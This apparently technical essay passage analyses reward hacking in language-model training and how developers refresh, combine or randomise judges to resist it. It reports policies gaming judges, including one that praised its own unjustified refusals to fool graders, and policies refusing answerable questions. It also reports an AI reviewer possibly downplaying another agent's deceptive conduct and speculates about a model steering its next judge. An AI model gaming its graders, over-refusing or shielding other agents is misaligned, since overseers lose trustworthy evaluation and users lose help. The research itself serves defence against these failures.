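Car-emission tests are a closer parallel, because the overseer was a fixed procedure. European regulators measured the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by running the cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a driving cycle last amended in the 1990s. In 2009 the European Union introduced mandatory emission targets based on the results. Official emissions, which had been falling by about 1% a year, began to fall by about 3% a year.

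*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official emissions figures with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. In 2001, cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2017 the gap was 39%. Over that period, average official emissions fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while estimated emissions on the road fell only about 10%, from 182 to 163 grams.

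Carmakers achieved most of this without crudely cheating the roller test. The test has to simulate air and rolling resistance, and manufacturers submitted lower values for these than independent testers measured. They also used the tolerances the procedure allowed. Tietge and colleagues cite several studies that attribute most of the gap's growth to loopholes and to tuning cars for the test. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, so a redesign looks somewhat like a training update.

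Some of the gap's growth had other causes, such as air conditioning, which uses fuel on the road but stays off during the test. The gap levelled off after 2015, perhaps because carmakers had used up most of the loopholes, or because they had already met that year's target and were under less pressure.

The test could not be bribed or won over, and sending the cars to a different laboratory would have made little difference if it followed the same procedure. Regulators value a test that gives the same result everywhere, but this also means that a carmaker has to learn it only once. Replacing the test helped. According to the ICCT, the research organisation behind these studies, the gap for cars registered in Germany in 2018 was 33% under the old procedure and 8% under the new one, though it then began to grow again.

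Later data show that a bad test can favour an industry even without much gaming. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used readings from fuel meters built into about 8 million cars. For cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, the gap under the new test was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test assumes that drivers use the battery far more than they do. Carmakers benefit from that assumption, but that alone doesn't show capture.

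The analogy is limited because carmakers employ engineers who study the test on purpose, and officials could have changed the procedure sooner. An overseer can also be gamed at one level and captured at another, so ordinary capture may have helped keep the old test in place for so long, though we can't tell from the emissions figures whether it did.

### Why the name matters

Carpenter and Moss worry about the word "capture" partly because a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment. Critics who see capture everywhere often recommend abolishing the regulation. Carpenter and Moss therefore distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. Whatever we call the problem of a gamed judge, we can similarly ask whether training against it is better than no training. One of Wang's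 judges all but destroyed a policy's accuracy, so no training would have been much better. The weak medical judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues did less damage, and the policy still scored higher on an outside benchmark than it had before training.

Whether we call this search capture matters most for staff rotation. Rotating officials disrupts bribery because the official who takes the money may not be there to collect the next payment. A developer who thinks of a gamed judge as captured might try the same remedy and send each answer to a different copy of the judge.

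Rotating among identical copies of a stateless judge would achieve nothing, since such a judge is already like an official who rotates after every case. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of exploits and 20% of ordinary answers, and the developer picks one of ten copies at random for each answer. Every copy computes the same function, which the policy has learned to exploit, so the exploit's acceptance rate is still 90%, and its lead over ordinary answers is still 70 percentage points.

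Rotating people ends a relationship and brings in someone with different habits and blind spots. Only the second effect could help here, and it requires drawing from judges that really differ rather than copies of the same judge.

Other remedies for capture fail in the same way. There are no gifts or later jobs with the firm to ban, and paying the judge to report bribes is pointless if nobody offers any. The useful remedies change what the judge rewards or what it can find out. The word "capture" fits better if the developer retrains the judge on the policy's answers, because those answers can then alter later verdicts.

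### Judges related to the policy

One objection is that a judge with no memory of a policy might still favour it because the two are related. Developers often build both from the same base model, or use a model to grade its own successor. The judge might find the policy convincing because its style is familiar. A more capable judge might recognise that the policy is related to it and deliberately grade it leniently.

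The Hugging Face investigation offers a small piece of evidence. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, mostly running a model that had also played a minor part in the incident. In a LessWrong discussion of the results titled *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a reader quoted a footnote about a misleading summary, in which one agent had failed to make clear that another agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem. The investigators had no specific evidence that either reviewer had played down the conduct on purpose. Without an unrelated model's reading of the same transcripts, it is impossible to say whether kinship between the models affected these assessments.

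Zhou's self-grading model, however, accepted hardly any of its own wrong answers once it had to commit to a new answer before grading. If loyalty had caused its earlier leniency, changing the order of work should not have removed nearly all of it. This small model, at least, seems more likely to have been deferring to whatever answer was on the page.

Favouritism would also have a limited effect on training. If a judge adds the same bonus to every answer from a related policy, subtracting the group's mean removes it. A judge that only accepts or rejects can't add a bonus, but it can accept more bad answers. If it accepts 90% of good answers, and favouritism raises its acceptance of bad ones from 30% to 50%, the expected gap in reward between good and bad answers falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Like random error, this slows learning without favouring any type of bad answer. Favouritism does more harm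 when the judge decides whether to approve a model for release, or compares it with a competitor's, because no group mean is subtracted.

A judge's favouritism towards its own model family can steer training only if it raises the scores of some of the policy's answers more than others, for example those most typical of the family's style. Training can then find this bias as it would any other blind spot. The judge would have had the bias from the first case, and another copy of the same judge would share it, so the developer would need a judge from a different family.

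## Updating the judge while the policy trains

A judge from a different model family has blind spots of its own, and the policy begins to learn them as soon as that judge starts grading. The developer can then refresh the judge again by replacing, retraining or re-instructing it, so that the policy no longer has a fixed target. An answer that passed at step 10 may fail at step 200. How much a refresh helps depends on how soon it comes and on what the new judge gets wrong.

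### Two clocks

Whether a refresh comes in time depends on how many steps an exploit needs to take hold and how many steps pass between refreshes. In Wang's experiments with frozen judges, the policies typically needed between 13 and 49 steps to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3. A refresh every 50 steps would have come too late for all 12 pairs of judge and policy, while a refresh every 10 steps would have come early enough for all of them. These numbers don't transfer directly to other experiments, partly because steps differ in size. Five steps in the experiments by Baldo and colleagues contain as many answers as 40 of Wang's.

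A late refresh is a problem because an exploit can take much longer to disappear than it took to spread. In the earlier example of the growth equation, an exploit that started at 1% makes up 25% of answers after 50 steps. If the developer then installs a judge that never accepts the exploit but still accepts 20% of ordinary answers, the exploit's log-odds fall by only 0.02 per step, after rising by 0.07 per step, and the exploit takes 175 steps to return to 1%. If the developer had refreshed the judge after 10 steps, the exploit would have been at 2% and would have taken 35 steps to return to 1%.

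This lag is a problem mainly on hard prompts, where ordinary answers seldom pass, so a rejected exploit scores little worse than they do. A judge can shorten the lag by giving the exploit a negative score instead of zero.

Removing one exploit delays exploitation for long only if the next one is rewarded much less often. Suppose an exploit takes hold after about 500 rewarded answers, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. If one exploit is rewarded five times per step and another four times, they would take hold at about steps 100 and 125. A refresh that removes only the first gains about 25 steps, because the second has been rewarded all along. If the second were rewarded once every two steps, the same refresh would gain about 900 steps.

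Updating the judge faster works if the update removes the leading exploit while it is still rare and doesn't open an easier one. If another exploit is almost as easy to find, the policy's search only shifts to that one. An update can even help the policy find an exploit sooner. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics judge, it became more accurate on ordinary answers but far more likely to accept one particular symbol.

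### A formula from 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made an early estimate of how much updating the judge helps. Its judges were reward models, which learn from pairs of answers with the better one marked, and then give any single answer a numerical score. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion weights labelled 100,000 pairs instead, and smaller judges learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then trained a policy against each small judge and tracked the scores the large model gave the policy's answers.

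The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the improvement in true quality, as measured by the large model. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the policy's answers have moved from where they started. Roughly, α is how much quality each unit of distance would add if the judge stayed accurate, and β is how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. The logarithm is natural.

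With α = 1 and β = 0.3, a policy that moves a distance of 10 against a frozen judge gains

10 × (1 − 0.3 × log 10) ≈ 3.1

This is close to the policy's maximum gain, which comes at a distance of about 10.3. By a distance of about 28, the policy is no better than when it started.

Now suppose the developer splits the same distance into four rounds and trains a new judge on fresh answers for each. Each round covers 2.5 and gains 2.5 × (1 − 0.3 × log 2.5) ≈ 1.8, so the four together gain about 7.3. In general, *k* equal rounds add

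β*d* log *k*

to the gain from a frozen judge. In this example that is 0.3 × 10 × log 4 ≈ 4.2. The peak also moves out, from a distance of about 10 to about 41, so the policy can train for longer before it starts to get worse.

| Rounds, *k* | Predicted gain at *d* = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 9.3 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 2.1 to the gain. The formula sets no upper limit, and a thousand rounds would gain 23.8, so it must fail at some point. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

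They derived the result for several rounds by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round add up. They left both assumptions for others to test.

Even on these assumptions, a refresh doesn't correct every kind of error. It leaves α unchanged, which Gao and colleagues link to noise in the judge's scores. Training a policy for high scores partly favors answers that scored well by chance, and a new judge of the same kind is just as noisy. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to the judge's errors on answers unlike those it learned from, which fresh data can correct. They also warn that the formula may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which the policies they tested could not do.

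A developer might instead try to make the policy change more slowly by penalising it for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment of the kind the formula describes (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The policy had 410 million weights, and most of the judges had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion weights replaced human labellers and also measured true quality.

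In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model marked the better answer in each pair. A new judge learned from these labels, and a policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds.

In the first round, true quality collapsed and turned negative once the divergence passed about 200 (a distance of about 14). By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every arrangement still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

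Two choices mattered most. One was which labels the new judge learned from:

- Pooling the labels from every round worked best.
- A sample of the same size as one round, drawn from all the rounds, did slightly better than the newest labels alone, but not as well as the full pool.

The starting point for each new policy also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it exploited the second judge as well and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

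The levelling off resembles the log *k* in the formula, probably by coincidence. The distances don't accumulate when every policy restarts from the original model. If α and β had also stayed constant, the fourth policy would have scored no better than the first. The gain must have come from better judges, so α and β didn't stay constant either. The scores may have levelled off because the pool grew by a smaller proportion each round, doubling in the second but growing by only a third in the fourth.

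The setup in which each policy continued from the last, so that distances accumulated, did worst. That doesn't refute the formula either, because the formula assumes short rounds, and these were long enough for the policy to go well past the peak. Each judge refresh came after the policy had learned the exploits, and restarting the policy made up for that delay.

The most successful arrangement also reverses the usual asymmetry of memory. The judge trains on labels pooled from every round, so its weights reflect how four successive policies behaved. The policy restarts from its base and loses what it learned against earlier judges. As a result, the fourth judge has learned from exploits that the fourth policy has yet to discover.

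A restart erases legitimate progress along with the exploits. Each policy has to relearn everything useful within one round, which Wolf and colleagues note limits how far it can improve. Retraining the judge also takes more compute as the pool grows.

### Penalties written during the run

A developer can refresh a judge much more often by changing its instructions instead of its weights. The system that Baldo and colleagues built leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

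reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the answer triggers

Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 answers, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and whether each beat its group's average. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring answers and describes any it finds. The system adds at most one penalty at a time, and only if the habit appears under at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list of penalties. The system retires a penalty if none of the sampled answers triggers it. All of this happens in the background, so training never pauses.

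Baldo and colleagues compared this with training on the reward model alone, using a policy with 35 billion parameters. They measured quality with outside benchmarks, which scored counselling from 1 to 6 and fiction from 0 to 100.

| | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, with penalties | Fiction, reward model alone | Fiction, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
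| Benchmark, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Policies trained with penalties ended with better benchmark results and lower reward model scores. Their benchmark results also peaked higher, so the penalties did more than prevent a late decline. The results still fell slightly after the peak, which suggests that some hacking continued.

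The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, so it might have scored answers higher for avoiding what it had penalised. Baldo and colleagues checked this for counselling by having two other models grade the same conversations. The advantage at the end of training was 0.45 points with the original grader and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two.

In counselling, the system wrote 20 penalties for habits such as asking several questions in one reply or explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked. Without penalties, more than 90% of the final policy's replies showed at least one of these habits. The average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two when penalties were used. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

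When trained on fiction without penalties, the policy came to write about one theme whatever the prompt, and almost every story contained the same word. Habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of training, 59% of reasoning passages named the website that the prompts came from, up from 1% at the start.

Letting the reward model see more of the policy's behaviour did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The reward model could see the earlier replies, so it might have marked down repetition, but without penalties the benchmark result still rose and then fell.

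### How fast the penalties really come

The system looks for new habits every five steps, but it added only 20 penalties in 200 steps, an average of one every ten steps. A particular habit can go unpenalized for much longer. The filler opening spread as it had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered it, and the system added the penalty against conversational filler only at step 47.

Part of this delay comes from sampling. If a habit appears at random in a given share of answers, one can calculate how often it will appear under at least two prompts in a sample of 32 answers.

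| Share of answers with the habit | Chance that a sample shows it under two or more prompts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 84% |

If an exploit appears in 1% of answers, the system would need about 25 samples, or 125 steps, to meet its own standard of evidence, even if the model reading the answers never missed anything. At 10%, it would usually need only one or two samples. A system like this can't prevent an exploit, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge, but it can catch one before it appears in most answers. Reading more answers in each sample would speed up the judge's updates, as would sampling more often.

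### Retraining on the discovered habits

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of penalties to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run. In each pair, the better answer triggered no penalties and scored high with the old reward model, while the worse one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

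The repaired reward model was no harder to hack than the original. When a policy trained on its score alone, the benchmark result again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing. The penalties that the system found in a run with the new model were mostly different from the earlier ones, so the repair had shifted the policy toward different exploits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on a fixed test set, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so the test did not reveal the change in their blind spots.

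However, the experiment tested only one refresh. The new reward model stayed frozen throughout the next run, which gave the policy 200 steps to find new habits. The result suggests that a developer can't collect a policy's exploits once, train them out of the judge and then go back to a frozen one, but it doesn't show that repeated retraining would fail.

### What a refreshed judge forgets

Retraining the judge can make it accept an exploit it had learned to reject. Suppose a policy has two exploits, A and B, and the developer always retrains the judge on the policy's latest answers alone. The first judge accepts A, so A fills the training data and the second judge learns to reject it. The policy then switches to B. The third judge's training data contain many examples of B and hardly any of A, so it may accept A again. The policy has probably not lost A entirely, and it can relearn A faster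 than it first learned it.

Similarly, in the fiction run, the system added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, retired it when the sampled answers stopped triggering it, and had to add it again at step 45. The rule for retiring penalties keeps the list short, but it can remove a penalty that is still needed to suppress a habit.

Keeping old examples is the obvious remedy, and Wolf and colleagues' results support it. *AMARIS* (2026) applies the same idea to written marking criteria. It gives the language model that revises the criteria records of past failures, and instructs it to penalise any recurring exploit more heavily than last time.

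*CARE* (2026) distinguishes criteria that contain a loophole from sets of criteria that don't mention a new kind of bad answer. Adding a penalty fills a gap in coverage, but a badly worded criterion stays in place and keeps rewarding the wrong thing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of methods that use written criteria, describes *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training research assistants, as continually writing negative rules for exploits that appear during training. This approach mainly fills gaps in coverage.

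### Where the labels come from

Retraining a judge requires a person or an automated system to label which of the new answers are good. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs did little better than chance. A developer who retrained the judge every five steps of a 200-step run, with 2,000 new labels each time, would need 80,000 labels.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight policy at Google DeepMind to study how to get more out of each label. They compared three schedules for the judge: training it once, retraining it from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 labels, and adjusting it slightly after every batch. They report that retraining more often gives better results but soon requires too much computation, which small adjustments avoid. Their full method needed fewer than 20,000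 labels to match the results of training the judge once with 200,000. Updating the judge doesn't account for all of that reduction, because the method also selects the pairs predicted to be most informative.

Earlier methods updated the judge continuously, but they worked for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal, but they don't attribute the collapse to reward hacking or any other particular cause.

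The judge can also be updated without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the judge on the original pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. If the policy has become twice as likely to write each answer in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. The paper proves that with enough data this produces the best available judge for the current policy's answers. The method also improved the final policy in tests on summaries and chat.

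But the method can only emphasise what the old data contain. If the starting policy produced an exploit in 0.01% of its answers, 30,000 pairs would include about six examples. The judge could easily learn the wrong lesson from so few examples, however much weight they received.

Most of this evidence also uses a large reward model in place of people. Gao, Wolf, Asghari and their colleagues all took labels from such a model and then used the same model to measure success. That model is itself a frozen, stateless judge. Retraining brings the small judge closer to the large one, but the experiments can't reveal the large one's blind spots. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

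### How the policy shapes the next judge

The next judge learns from answers the policy wrote, so the policy influences that judge even when an outsider supplies the labels. A judge learns about an exploit most directly from pairs in which only one answer contains it. If a share *p* of answers contain the exploit, the share of such pairs is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Among 1,000 pairs, that is about 20 when 1% of answers contain the exploit, 500 at 50%, and 20 again at 99%. A nearly universal exploit is therefore as hard to learn about from fresh pairs as a rare one, which is another reason to refresh the judge early or keep answers from before the exploit spread.

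The influence is stronger if the old judge or a related model also supplies the labels. When the counselling reward model was repaired, the preferred answers had to score in the old model's top quarter. The new model learned to penalise the listed habits, but it also learned from answers that the old model scored highly, including any unlisted bad habits in them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge and a policy that keep adapting to each other can settle on the same shortcuts unless something outside the loop, such as human preference data, corrects them.

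A refresh procedure can also have blind spots. If the model that writes the penalties never detects a certain kind of bad answer, the updates eliminate other kinds but leave that one. In effect, the policy trains against one larger judge, made up of the reward model and the penalty writer, and the way that judge works stays the same throughout the run.

Ideally, repeatedly retraining the judge on the answers it had encouraged would eventually leave it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues connect this stable point to performative prediction, a theory of models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. Under this theory, repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge if, among other conditions, a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a slight change in the reward can lead the policy to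 a completely different kind of answer, so retraining may still converge but isn't guaranteed to.

### Which side leads

Strategic classification is the related study of people who change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, such as spammers who reword emails to pass a filter. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that how fast each side updates relative to the other determines which one leads. The leader commits to a move, and the follower responds to it.

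The side that updates more slowly leads, meaning that it has to plan for the other side's reaction. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find whatever passes it, so the designer has to choose a filter that will hold up after they adapt. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change tactics once a week, the spammers have to choose tactics based on how many emails will get through after the filter has reacted. Ride-hailing drivers have used a fast pricing algorithm in this way, by logging off together to trigger higher fares and then logging back on.

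Both sides can be better off when the algorithm is the faster side. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm predicts an outcome from people's measured features, and people can inflate those features by up to a limit *B*. Suppose *B* is 2 and the true effect of the features has size 1.

| | Algorithm leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| How far people inflate their features | 2 | 1 |
| How much this raises their predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
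| Algorithm's loss, apart from unavoidable noise | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the algorithm leads, people inflate their features as much as they can, so the algorithm has to discount those features heavily in advance. People hold back when they lead, because they know that inflating too much will make the algorithm give the features less weight.

When the judge is frozen, the developer moves first by committing to it, and the policy has the whole training run to adapt. If the judge is updated only rarely, the policy has nearly as much time to adapt to each version, so each new judge must withstand a lot of searching for flaws. This may be why pooled labels helped so much in the four-round experiment, where each judge stayed in use for 6,000 steps.

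A very fast judge would become the follower, but the benefits in the example probably wouldn't carry over. People in the example hold back because they learn from results that arrive after the algorithm has reacted. In ordinary training, the current judge scores each answer before the judge is updated, and the policy's update reinforces the answers that scored well. The policy therefore has no incentive to hold back and can't deliberately steer the next judge. A model that could reason about its own training might choose answers for their effect on the next judge, as the drivers did with the fare algorithm. Zrnic and colleagues also assume a large gap between the two speeds, so their results don't cover a judge that changes every five steps while the policy changes at every step.

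An email provider can update its spam filter more often, but it can't slow the spammers down. A developer controls the pace of both the judge and the policy, so it can pause the policy's training while it updates the judge. Wolf and colleagues paused training between rounds, then reset the policy to its starting point.

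## Drawing the judge at random

Even when a developer refreshes the judge, the policy trains against that one judge until the next update. The developer can instead keep several different judges and pick one at random to grade each answer, so that an answer that would fool one judge often goes to another.

Training follows the average of thousands of rewards, so no single verdict matters much. Suppose a developer draws each of *m* judges equally often, and judge *i* accepts a given exploit at rate *aᵢ*. The exploit's overall acceptance rate is then

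(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₘ) / *m*

Drawing a judge at random gives the exploit the same score, on average, as having all *m* judges grade every answer and averaging their verdicts. It therefore pushes the policy the same way as averaging, with fewer judge calls but more noise. If an exploit fools one judge in four, averaging gives it 0.25 every time, while random drawing gives it 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

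### How many judges it takes

Suppose each exploit always fools one judge and never fools the others, and every judge accepts 20% of ordinary answers. Training reinforces an exploit only if the judges accept it more often than they accept the policy's other answers. The last column uses the replicator equation with a learning speed of 0.1 per step.

| Judges in the pool | Exploit's acceptance rate | Lead over ordinary answers | Steps to grow from 1% to half of all answers |
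|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +80 points | 57 |
| 2 | 50% | +30 points | 153 |
| 4 | 25% | +5 points | 919 |
| 6 | 17% | −3 points | Never; it shrinks |

Training still reinforces the exploit slowly with four judges, but makes it rarer with six. In general, an exploit that fools *k* of *m* judges dies out if *k*/*m* is below the acceptance rate of ordinary answers. On hard prompts, where the judges might accept only 5% of ordinary answers, the developer would need more than 20 judges. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploits increase rapidly on those prompts.

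Drawing judges at random doesn't help against an exploit that fools every judge, because the exploit is accepted equally often whichever judge the developer draws. An exploit that fools two judges out of six passes 33% of the time and still becomes more common. A larger pool also contains more blind spots, so below the threshold number of judges the policy may learn several weakly rewarded exploits instead of one strongly rewarded one.

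### Averaging, unanimity and dropped answers

A developer who can run every judge on every answer has other options. One is a unanimity rule, under which an answer passes only if all the judges accept it. Another is to drop disputed answers by giving them the group's mean score, so that their advantage is zero. The table compares these rules for four judges, each of which independently rejects 10% of good answers.

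| Rule | Score of an exploit that fools one judge | Score of an exploit that fools all four | Average score of a good answer | Judge calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.25 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 1 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 1 | 0.66 | 4 |
| Dropping disputes | No effect on training | 1 | 1, but the rule drops 34% of them | 4 |

Requiring every judge to pass an answer is the strictest rule against exploits that fool only some judges. However, ordinary answers also pass less often under this rule, which increases the lead of an exploit that fools every judge. If the ordinary pass rate falls from 20% to 10%, that exploit's lead grows from 80 percentage points to 90. Dropping answers the judges disagree on stops rewarding an exploit that fools only some of them, but never makes it rarer.

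*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging and dropping with pairs of judges, using a 4-billion-weight policy and written marking criteria. On a medical benchmark, the policy scored 0.296 after training with one judge, 0.338 with another and 0.307 with the average of the two. Dropping the 5% or so of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. With a second pair, and each judge's score weighted by its confidence, the policy reached 0.364 with dropping and 0.330 without, compared with 0.339 after training with the better judge alone.

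These gains may be partly luck. Dropping 2% of answers instead of 5% gave a worse result than dropping none, which suggests that similar runs can differ a lot by chance. On a science benchmark, where the researchers trained each version five times, the best ensemble's lead over the best single judge (0.412 to 0.406) was not statistically significant. They also warn that dropping answers the judges disagree on can remove cases in which one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses.

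### Where drawing and averaging part ways

Drawing a judge at random is exactly equivalent to averaging only if the training program uses plain differences from the group's mean. Dividing those differences by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, breaks the exact equivalence.

Suppose a group of 16 answers includes one exploit that fools one judge in four, and every judge accepts the same three of the other 15 answers. The exploit's advantage is 0.12 if the developer averages over the judges. If the developer instead draws one judge for the whole group, the advantage is 0.07 on average, so the two methods differ only slightly.

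The gap is much larger if the judges reject all 15 of the other answers. With averaging, the exploit scores 0.25 and the rest score zero, and the division turns this small lead into an advantage of 3.75. The advantage would be the same if the exploit had fooled all four judges, and adding more judges to the average would not reduce it. With random drawing, the exploit gets an advantage of 3.75 in a quarter of such groups and zero in the others, for an average of 0.94. On the hardest prompts, drawing one judge can therefore be better than averaging them all.

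Using the same judge for every answer in a group probably helps. If each answer got its own randomly drawn judge, a mediocre answer could beat a better one because its judge was more lenient.

### Blind spots that judges share

Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in judges, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. With several judges, one can split the bias into a part they all share and a part specific to each. Averaging over *m* judges divides each judge's specific bias by *m* but leaves the shared part unchanged, so a pool helps less when more of the bias is shared.

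Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight policy against a single reasoning judge with 4 billion weights. The policy learned to praise its own unjustified refusals, which fooled both that judge and a reference judge with about 30 times as many weights.

The behaviour also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses different prompts and has another model, GPT-4.1, compare pairs of answers. On the creative-writing prompts, the policy beat the benchmark's baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, and it ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's prompt to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. If a developer had drawn at random from these three judges, the policy would probably have earned high rewards from any of them.

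These three judges were not independent, however. The small judge had learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and OpenAI made both the reference judge and GPT-4.1. When Liu and colleagues trained small judges without that imitation, each policy fooled only the judge it was trained against and its scores from the reference judge fell, so a mixed pool would have helped in that case. The original policy also won only 39% of comparisons on the benchmark's harder prompts, although another policy trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs won 86%.

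Exploits can also carry over between judges from different developers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a policy on programming problems while a judge penalised any cheating it detected. Over three runs, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. Three judges from other developers, which the policy had never trained against, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

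Zhou tested a unanimity rule on the small model that had trained on its own verdicts. Judges from three model families unanimously accepted 44% of its wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. After training, 581 wrong answers passed all three judges, compared with about 497 if the judges had erred independently. Most of the failure therefore came from each judge being lenient towards these answers, and a smaller part came from correlated mistakes. Training directly against the unanimous verdict did not help either.

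Zhou also gives a general argument against combining judges. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges otherwise err independently. Then any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns a pass into a fail will also accept more wrong answers as they become more plausible. So will drawing a judge at random. The argument depends on the assumption that one shared signal drives the errors. The correlations between Zhou's judges were moderate, at 0.29 to 0.38, so real judges seem to share only part of such a signal.

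Judges can also share mistaken rejections. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies to answer trivia questions or say they didn't know. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and an admission of ignorance 0.5. Strict judges rejected correct answers about the capitals of former countries, and the policies stopped answering such questions even though they retained knowledge of the capitals. A majority vote of five judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former capitals. Outside the training set, the two policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they had previously answered correctly.

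Another of their experiments suggests that partial disagreement between judges can still help a lot. When a grader rejected 80% of the correct answers to certain types of question, refusals on new questions of those types rose by 39 percentage points. When it rejected 50%, they rose by only 10. This makes sense because answering earns more reward than admitting ignorance only if the grader accepts more than half of the answers. A few judges that don't share the doubt could be enough to bring the acceptance rate for a type of question back above half.

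Research on reward models supports the same conclusion. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members made some of the same errors. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. A developer choosing a pool should therefore look for judges that make different mistakes on the policy's answers, and high average accuracy is little evidence that they do.

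### Varying the criteria or the prompt

Keeping one judge and varying the criteria it grades on takes fewer resources than drawing from several judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the grading criteria from the reward at each training step. They used the same remaining criteria for every answer to a prompt, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. They measured true quality on separate benchmarks, using a stronger judge from another company.

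Removing half the criteria raised the 8-billion-weight policy's average quality score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It slowed the hacking but did not stop it. In science, quality still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method. The smallest policy gained nothing in medicine at that setting.

It is not clear why the method helps. Yang and colleagues show that, before the division by the standard deviation, removing criteria at random changes only the scale of the expected advantage. It also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. They suggest that this noise discourages the policy from relying on any one criterion, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

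Duplicate criteria weaken the method much as similar judges weaken a pool. If three criteria express the same requirement and the program removes each independently half the time, the requirement disappears in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and removing them together, which improved the results further.

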